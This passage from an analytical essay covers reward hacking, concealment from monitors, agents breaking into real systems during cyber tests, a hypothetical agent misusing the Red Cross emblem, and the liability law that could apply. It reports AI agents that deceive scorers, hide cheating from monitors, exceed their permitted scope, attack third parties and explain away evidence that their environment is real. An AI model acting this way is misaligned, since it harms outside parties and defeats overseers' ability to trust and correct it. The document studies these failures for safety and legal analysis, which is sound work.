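In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden trace part of the problem to the scoring. Suppose an accepted flag is worth $R$, the scorer detects cheating with probability $d$, and a detected cheat loses only the credit. On an impossible task, cheating earns $(1-d)R$ on average, while stopping earns nothing. Gans and Holden conclude that an unauthorised attempt is never worse than giving up if it has no other downside.

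A fine $F$ for detected cheating would change this if

$$F > \frac{1-d}{d}\,R.$$

At a detection rate of 10%, the fine would have to exceed nine times the value of the task. OpenAI could instead give credit for stopping, but at that detection rate the credit would have to exceed $0.9R$. An agent with less than a 90% chance of success would then do better to stop, even on a solvable task. The operator can withhold the credit on solvable tasks, but it must know which tasks those are, and ExploitGym's makers had not managed to remove all the impossible ones.

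Penalties also encourage concealment. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and concealment reduces the agent's reward by 5%. Without a penalty, open cheating yields a reward of 1 and concealed cheating 0.95. If detected cheats lose their reward, the expected rewards fall to 0.2 and 0.75. In general, under Hochberg's model of RL, a penalty favours concealed over open cheating whenever concealment lowers the detection rate by more than it lowers the reward.

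In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) concludes more broadly that training can teach an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles. This can happen under the same incentive, where the agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some only when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Further training may then make the agent better at evading the monitor and so less safe. Separate training in good behaviour may not help if the agent can tell the two settings apart.

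The July incident fits this argument but does not confirm it. METR found that agents had disguised commands, mostly as small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents wrote openly about this in their reasoning and said they aimed to deceive the scorer rather than people. Hochberg accepts that the incident does not show that training against a monitor taught the agents to hide.

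### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber tests, and it later found a fourth, from January 2026. Claude did not have to escape the test environment in any of these cases, because a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. An outside company had built the tests, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which the testers were relying on to contain it.

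An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript.

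Claude Mythos 5's behaviour worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of them.

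Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It had reported milder forms of both problems before, so it had foreseen the kind of behaviour but not how severe it would be. Its pre-release tests had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

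Ordinary testing would have had trouble finding this. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a set of 1,000 runs would contain no such attack 96% of the time. But four of the six runs came from a single exercise, so a tester who happened to choose that exercise might have seen the problem quickly.

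Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope helped only briefly. When Anthropic inserted the reminder just before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. Written rules are therefore less reliable than closing the connection.

One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably in tests. Anthropic has also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release testing and set security requirements for outside testers. In a replica of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.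 The newer models wrote that they thought they were in a simulation, which this time was true, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Isolation would not have helped, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

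### An agent that poses as the Red Cross

These agents were all attacking something, which gives an operator reason to be careful. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, describe a purely defensive agent in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025). Their hypothetical agent is a military program trained by RL to minimise successful attacks on a computer network.

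Agents that defend military networks can often use decoys, which make one system look like another. An agent might learn from past data that attackers seldom target systems belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), or read online that the organisation has protected status. If the enemy obeys the law, presenting the military network as the ICRC's would reduce attacks and earn the agent more reward. Nobody would have told the agent to do this, and its operators might not notice, since the only visible result would be fewer attacks.

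International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, forbids improper use of the red cross emblem. The rule is in Article 38 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Kwik and Wiese argue that misuse breaches the rule whether or not the operators intended or foresaw it. They describe the ban as absolute, unlike the ban on perfidy, which covers killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing their trust and requires an intention to deceive. A leading commentary treats any improper use of the emblem as a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". By the same reasoning, it makes no difference whether the agent fools a person or another machine.

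The commentary supports only part of this, because it establishes only that the trick need not succeed. A state could still argue that "use" of an emblem implies somebody who knows about it, and Kwik and Wiese call their assessment an initial one. Their conclusion is probably right for the state's own responsibility, because international law generally does not require fault unless the particular rule does. For individual criminal responsibility, however, the same Protocol makes misuse of the emblem a grave breach only if it is wilful and perfidious and causes death or serious injury.

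The law also treats similar disguises differently. Kwik and Wiese think posing as a civilian network would be permissible in pure defence, but the legality of posing as the enemy's network depends on how the rules are read. An agent that chose decoys by their effect on the number of attacks would have no incentive to take this difference into account.

They suggest either training the agent further under human supervision, to limit which addresses, signs and domains it may imitate, or adding a shield that blocks forbidden decoys. The shield would be safer, because training alone makes a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as an emblem in cyberspace, and lawyers disagree about whether, for example, a domain name or an internet address qualifies.

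The second remedy is a digital emblem that an agent would find extremely hard to forge. The ICRC is developing one based on digital certificates, and it has been tested at an exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. This would protect the trust that the emblem depends on if attackers check for the certificate. But until protected organisations have widely adopted it, an attacker could not safely assume that an emblem without a certificate is fake.

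### Laws that ask what was foreseeable

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a person seeking compensation must ordinarily show negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Courts have long had to decide how specific the foresight must be. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it later caught fire. The company that had chartered the ship did not have to pay for the fire because the court found that nobody could reasonably have expected the oil to burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in an explosion. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

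In the terms used for RL agents, negligence usually requires foresight of the kind of harm and not of the act. The rate matters as well. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if

$$B < P\,L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. If OpenAI had faced such a claim, the warnings of May and June would have made it hard to argue that $P$ was tiny, and monitors that it already owned would have made $B$ fairly small. Hugging Face might have faced a different obstacle, because courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss in negligence.

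The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". An agent that discovers a harmful strategy while people use it as intended fits that definition poorly, but the strategy may still count as a foreseeable risk of ordinary use. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would include the Red Cross agent. It also largely exempts research and testing before a release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

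The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, even if the manufacturer was careful. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

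Foresight still matters in two ways. The court considers reasonably foreseeable use of the product, and manufacturers can generally escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence does not depend on what the manufacturer itself knew. A company selling a Go program with KataGo's weakness in 2022 might have struggled to use this defence, because researchers had published a method of training adversaries against a fixed agent in 2019. The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons and does not cover property or data used exclusively for professional purposes.

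The legal duty to review weapons comes closest to requiring a forecast. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC's commentary, the state must consider normal or expected use but need not foresee every possible misuse. A defensive cyber agent might not be reviewed at all if officials do not consider it a weapon or means of warfare. If an agent keeps learning after the review, its policy will no longer be the one the reviewers examined.

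Publishing a description of a behaviour can make it more foreseeable. Kwik and Wiese write that the hardest step was realising that an agent might imitate the Red Cross at all. Their article appeared in December 2025, so a military developer would now find it harder to call that behaviour unforeseeable.

### Should liability depend on foresight?

Strict liability makes an operator pay for harm regardless of how careful it was. One argument for it is that the operator chooses the tasks, the safeguards and the number of agents, and also holds most of the evidence. A victim suing for negligence needs that evidence to show what the operator should have expected. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

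Economists add that negligence law does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. If a round of cyber tests has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing €50 million of damage to outsiders, even with every reasonable precaution, the expected damage is €50,000 per round. A strictly liable operator would cancel any round it valued at less than that, whereas an operator liable only for negligence could run as many rounds as it liked.

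One argument for a foreseeability test is that nobody can take specific precautions against harm nobody could imagine, so making the operator pay shifts the loss without preventing it. Insurers might otherwise spread the loss, but they need a failure rate to set a premium, and there may be none for new strategies. It can also seem unfair to penalise a company that did everything anyone could have asked of it.

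A more practical worry is that if companies must pay for every accident during safety tests, they may test less or disclose less, even though the tests benefit people outside the company. METR's investigators had a similar concern about publicity, and acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after serious incidents.

The deterrence argument is weaker for these agents than it first appears. OpenAI could monitor its evaluations, run fewer agents at once or remove the impossible tasks without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. An operator who must pay for harm it did not foresee has a reason to take such general precautions. The worry about disclosure is harder to answer. Strict liability would probably work better alongside a duty to report incidents to an independent body, which Hochberg recommends for other reasons.

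English law already contains a compromise between strict liability and a foreseeability test. Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 case about a burst reservoir, someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land is liable if it escapes, however careful they were. In a 1993 case about solvent that had seeped from a tannery into a water supply, the House of Lords added that the kind of damage must have been foreseeable. Under a similar rule for AI agents, an operator would be liable for foreseeable kinds of damage even if its sandbox was well tested and nobody had predicted how the agent would get out. English courts have since confined the *Rylands* rule to unusual and dangerous uses of land, so Parliament would probably have to legislate to create one for AI agents.
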